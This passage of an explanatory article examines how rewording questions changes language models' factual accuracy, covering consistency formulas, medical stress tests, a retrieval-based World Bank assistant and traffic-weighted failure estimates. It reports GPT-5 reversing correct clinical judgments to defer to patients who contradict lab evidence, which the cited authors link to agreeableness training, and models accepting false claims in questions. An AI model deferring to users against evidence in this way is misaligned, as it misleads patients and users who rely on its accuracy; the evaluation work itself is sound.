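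The test leaves out the cases that matter most for factual questions. The paraphrases appear to reword only the prompt template around each example. IMDB, BoolQ and ToRR supply the text that the model needs, and none of the tasks requires the model to recall a rare fact without answer options. All nine models were open, although the ToRR results include closed models from 2024 such as GPT-4o.

The researchers' own argument implies that models would give unsteady answers about rare facts, because they haven't mastered those facts. GPT-5.5, for example, answered only half of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly.

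### Hard questions or unlucky wordings?

A model can get a question wrong because the question is too hard in any wording or because the benchmark happens to use a wording the model handles badly. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) developed a way to separate these causes in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* Let θ be the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly, and let A be the model's average accuracy, which is the average of θ over all questions.

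Paraphrastic consistency is the chance that two wordings of the same question are either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly:

Paraphrastic consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)]

The total variance in correctness is A(1 − A), and the part that comes from wording is the average of θ(1 − θ). Therefore:

Share of variance due to wording = average of [θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)]

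These three invented models all have an accuracy of 80%:

| Pattern of answers | Paraphrastic consistency | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions always right, 20% always wrong | 100% | 0% |
| 70% always right, 10% always wrong, 20% right in half of the wordings | 90% | 31% |
| Every question right in 80% of wordings | 68% | 100% |

The first model needs more knowledge or better reasoning. The third can already answer every question, so it needs steadier retrieval or a vote over its answers to several wordings of each one.

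The lowest possible consistency for a given accuracy is 1 − 2A(1 − A). It is 68% at an accuracy of 80% and 92% at an accuracy of 96%, so consistency above 90% isn't impressive in a very accurate model. The earlier model with 90 easy questions and 10 unsteady ones has a consistency of 95%, but 62.5% of its variance comes from wording. It errs only on questions that it answers correctly in most other setups. The remaining 37.5% comes from the difference in difficulty between those ten questions and the other 90.

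To apply the method, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one kind of problem, the model must decide whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, the conclusion might be that a woman is bowling a strike, and the new sentence might be that the ball falls into the gutter.

In one comparison of two models, both now old, the model that was more accurate on the standard test was less consistent when the problems were paraphrased. On problems based on image captions, DeBERTa scored 91.2% on the standard test, and the older RoBERTa scored 86.7%. On the paraphrases, DeBERTa had an estimated accuracy of 80.5% and a consistency of 84.1%, while RoBERTa had an estimated accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%. By the formula above, wording accounts for about 51% of DeBERTa's variance and 38% of RoBERTa's.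 The comparison is rough because the researchers used RoBERTa's confidence to choose the problems and then reweighted the results to correct for this.

In three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was also more consistent on paraphrases written by a language model than on those written by people. The people saw the whole problem and made larger changes, sometimes adding small details. This supports the earlier suspicion that automatic rewording makes models look steadier than they are with real users.

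### Two medical tests with reworded cases

People often describe the same medical facts in very different language. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, DiagnosisQA and MedQA. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Entailment models, judge models and a clinician then checked the 2,000 rewordings, and 1,761 remained.

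The table shows four of the models. A question is unsteady if at least one wording changes whether the model's answer is correct.

| Model | DiagnosisQA: accuracy | DiagnosisQA: unsteady | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 25% | 29% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 30% | 49% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 20% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 77% | 18% | 72% | 37% |

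On DiagnosisQA, the two most accurate models in the table were also the steadiest. On MedQA, the order was reversed, and the most accurate of all 16 models was the least steady. Qwen2.5-1.5B was steady on MedQA mainly because it got most questions wrong in every wording. Accuracy and steadiness should rise together as accuracy nears 100%, but none of these models was close to that level.

A single rewording changed the models' answers much less often, between 7% and 17% of the time on average. Reframing the question and translating clinical language into everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding abbreviations or switching from active to passive generally had less effect. The same model could therefore give less steady answers in a service for patients than in one for doctors.

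The researchers ran the models in a compressed form, which uses less memory. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B at full precision instead, the share of DiagnosisQA questions it answered unsteadily fell from 20% to 12%. Compression had little effect on some other models and made one steadier, so a deployer should test the exact version users will get.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) included larger models in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They used six sets of 40 newly written clinical cases, each with a clean and a stressed version. In one set, the model judged how urgent a case was, and the stressed version replaced clinical terms with everyday language, such as "I've been throwing up blood". In another, the patient contradicted the medical evidence, for example by denying that they drank alcohol when their blood tests suggested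 liver damage from drinking.

The flip rates below are shares of the judgments that were correct in the clean version. The second column is for the urgency cases, and the 38 for Qwen3-8B is inferred from its flip rate.

| Model | Correct in clean version | Flipped by everyday language | Flipped by a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 of 40 | 5.1% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
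| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 of 40 | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 39 of 40 | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-Int4 (compressed) | 39 of 40 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 of 40 | 21.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 34 of 40 | 29.4% | 50.0% |

For everyday language, the results partly support Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. The five models with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest flip rates. But Qwen3-8B, which got only one fewer case right than those five, lost about a fifth of its correct judgments. A one-case difference on a 40-case test can't reliably separate models, so clean accuracy barely indicated the problem.

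The contradiction cases measure something different, because a patient's denial is new information, but rejecting the laboratory evidence outright is still a serious mistake. GPT-5 reversed nine correct judgments, and in five of those cases the other three large models stayed correct. Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they didn't test this explanation.

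They also warn that a low flip rate can hide a model that does badly in general. That is true in principle, but their example, Qwen-Int4, is less convincing. It judged urgency correctly in 39 of the 40 clean cases and kept nearly all of those judgments, yet they argue that its judgments were "absent, not stable" because it scored poorly at extracting facts from noisy case histories.

The extraction score is hard to interpret. It multiplies the share of relevant facts that the model found by the share of its stated facts that were relevant, then adds one to the answer's length in tokens and divides by the logarithm of that sum. Both shares are at most 1, so even a one-token answer couldn't score more than about 3.3. GPT-5's reported score is 4.98, which suggests that the published formula omits a scaling factor.

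### What changes when the model answers from documents?

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches their own documents for relevant passages and adds them to a model's prompt. Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, tested such a system before its public release. It uses Apertus, an open Swiss model, to answer questions about World Bank documents. For comparison, they also tested the system with GPT-5.

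The researchers asked 189 questions about single facts and 136 that mostly required combining information from several passages. Two judge models checked whether each answer agreed with the reference and covered its main facts. A separate score measured how similar the embeddings of the answer and the reference were.

| Questions | Model | Embedding similarity | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
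| Single fact | Apertus | 90.6% | 69.0% |
| Single fact | GPT-5 | 92.0% | 84.7% |
| Combined information | Apertus | 94.0% | 58.5% |
| Combined information | GPT-5 | 94.6% | 85.7% |

On the combined questions, the two models had nearly identical similarity scores but differed by 27 points in correctness. Apertus's answers were also more similar to the references on the combined questions than on the single-fact questions, even though fewer were correct.

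For example, when asked how much money the World Bank had approved for Madagascar, Comoros and Mozambique under a climate programme, Apertus listed Comoros's amount for Madagascar and Mozambique's amount for Comoros. The answer had the right countries, the right programme and several real figures, but it was false. Retrieving the right document doesn't prevent this kind of error.

Dandapani and colleagues haven't checked the two judges' combined verdict against a panel of people, but the 27-point gap is probably too large for judging errors alone to explain.

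The system should refuse questions that its documents don't cover, even when a closed-book test would count refusal as a failure, as with "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" A model's closed-book accuracy therefore can't predict how well it will follow this rule. To test the rule, the researchers asked the system 200 ordinary trivia questions from TriviaQA. Apertus refused 35% of them and GPT-5 refused 86.5%.

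#### False claims in the question

The researchers also wrote 110 questions based on a false claim, such as a wrong description of how a government planned to fund a project. Apertus corrected the claim in 7.3% of its answers and GPT-5 in 18.2%. The headline figure, that Apertus accepted 92.7% of the false claims, is the share of its answers that didn't correct the claim. It can include answers that didn't accept the claim either, such as those saying that the documents didn't cover the subject.

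On questions it answered correctly when the claim was true, Apertus failed to correct the false version 53% of the time, though this figure covers only 15 questions. The researchers describe the answers to these questions as facts that the model knows, but it could have copied them from the true claim in each question. Copying would explain why GPT-5 without any documents answered 67% of the true versions correctly, more than either system with documents.

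When the question also included a politically loaded remark, GPT-5 with documents corrected the false claim more often, in 26% to 30% of cases. Without documents, it corrected the claim slightly less often, in 16% to 17% of cases compared with 19%. The differences without documents are small and could be noise, but a change of wording may still have a different effect once the model can search for information.

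### From a flip rate to a failure rate

A flip rate describes the variants in a test, so it can differ from the failure rate in use, which depends on what people ask. Test designers usually choose equal numbers of each variant, or choose variants they expect to cause trouble, and users' questions don't follow either pattern.

If a deployer knows roughly how often each kind of question occurs, the expected accuracy is:

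Expected accuracy = sum over all kinds of: share of traffic × [a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c]

Here a is accuracy on the benchmark wording, f is the flip rate for that kind of question, and c is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. Suppose that a model has a benchmark accuracy of 90% and that tests produce these invented figures:

| Kind of question | Share of traffic | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
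|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the benchmark wording | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday rewording | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Another language | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Misleading text | 5% | 50% | 0% |

Weighted by traffic, the model loses 0.25 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 5.75% of its correct answers. This lowers accuracy by 0.90 × 5.75 ≈ 5.2 points, and the corrected answers add back 0.10 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.10 × 10) = 0.6 points. Expected accuracy is about 85.4%.

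Relying on the benchmark would give an expected accuracy of 90%, while simply averaging the three nonzero flip rates, which gives 25%, would lead to a prediction of 67.5%. If misleading text made up 15% of traffic instead of 5%, with fewer questions close to the benchmark wording, the same model's expected accuracy would fall to about 80.9%.

The calculation assumes that people in every group ask equally hard questions. But speakers of another language may ask about local matters that the benchmark doesn't cover, and people who include misleading text may be confused about a difficult subject. A sample of real questions, with personal information removed and answers checked by people, avoids this assumption. It can also include questions that test designers wouldn't think of.

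A worst-case error rate should never go into this formula. GPT-5's worst-of-five error rate on TruthfulQA was more than twice its rate for a single trained rewording, and someone who asks once faces a rate closer to the lower one. The worst case matters more when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words, because some are likely to use a wording that fails. It also matters when someone deliberately looks for a wording that produces a false answer.

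Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 5.1% flip rate in the everyday-language cases comes from two flips out of 39, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If a deployer checks 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%. With 40 questions and no failures, it could still be around 7%.

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. A deployer should check whether the card reports factual accuracy separately for different languages and wordings, because the deployer can then reweight the figures to match its own traffic, which isn't possible with a single overall score. An overall score may also come from a version of the model with web search that the deployer doesn't plan to use.

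### Can disagreement or confidence flag doubtful answers?

If a question has only one right answer and a model answers two wordings of it differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. A system could therefore ask each question in two wordings and send any disagreement to a person. How well this works depends on why the model makes mistakes.

The model in the earlier example always answers 90 questions correctly and answers the other 10 correctly in 60% of wordings, so it gets an average of four wrong when a user asks all 100 once. If its wrong answers to a question are always the same, asking again in a second wording changes the answer to 4.8 questions on average (10 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4), including 2.4 of the four errors. Comparing the two answers therefore catches 60% of the errors, but about half of the answers it flags were already correct. With two extra wordings, the check catches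 84% of the errors and flags an average of 7.2 questions.

Another model might answer 96 of 100 questions correctly under every wording and repeat the same wrong answer to each of the other four. Its accuracy is also 96%, but comparing its answers across wordings catches none of its errors. That comparison can detect only errors that change with the phrasing.

Repeating a question in the same words can also miss some of these errors, because a wording that reliably leads to a wrong answer will produce the same mistake again. Repetition still has some value when the model samples its answers, since Wei and colleagues found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right.

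Asking the model how confident it is takes less effort. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence, using eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. Probes trained on the models' internal activations were the most reliable, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's weights. For models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers were workable alternatives.

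Mahaut and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was often unstable when they paraphrased or translated the input. A low confidence score may therefore be due to the phrasing, and a high score for one wording doesn't mean another wording would score as high. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The medical models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested were often badly overconfident. Qwen2.5-3B gave its chosen MedQA option an average probability of 90% but was right only 40% of the time. Across the models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.18 on MedQA and 0.41 on DiagnosisQA. These probabilities came from comparing the answer letters, not from confidence ratings stated by the models.

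The correlations compare different models, so they don't show whether a single model's confidence can flag its doubtful answers. An overconfident model could assign 95% confidence to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones, and a 90% threshold would then separate them perfectly. A deployer can test this by grading a few hundred answers to real questions and comparing the error rates above and below a chosen threshold. The deployer can also reword the questions in that sample to see how many errors a second wording would catch, and whether that justifies answering every question twice.
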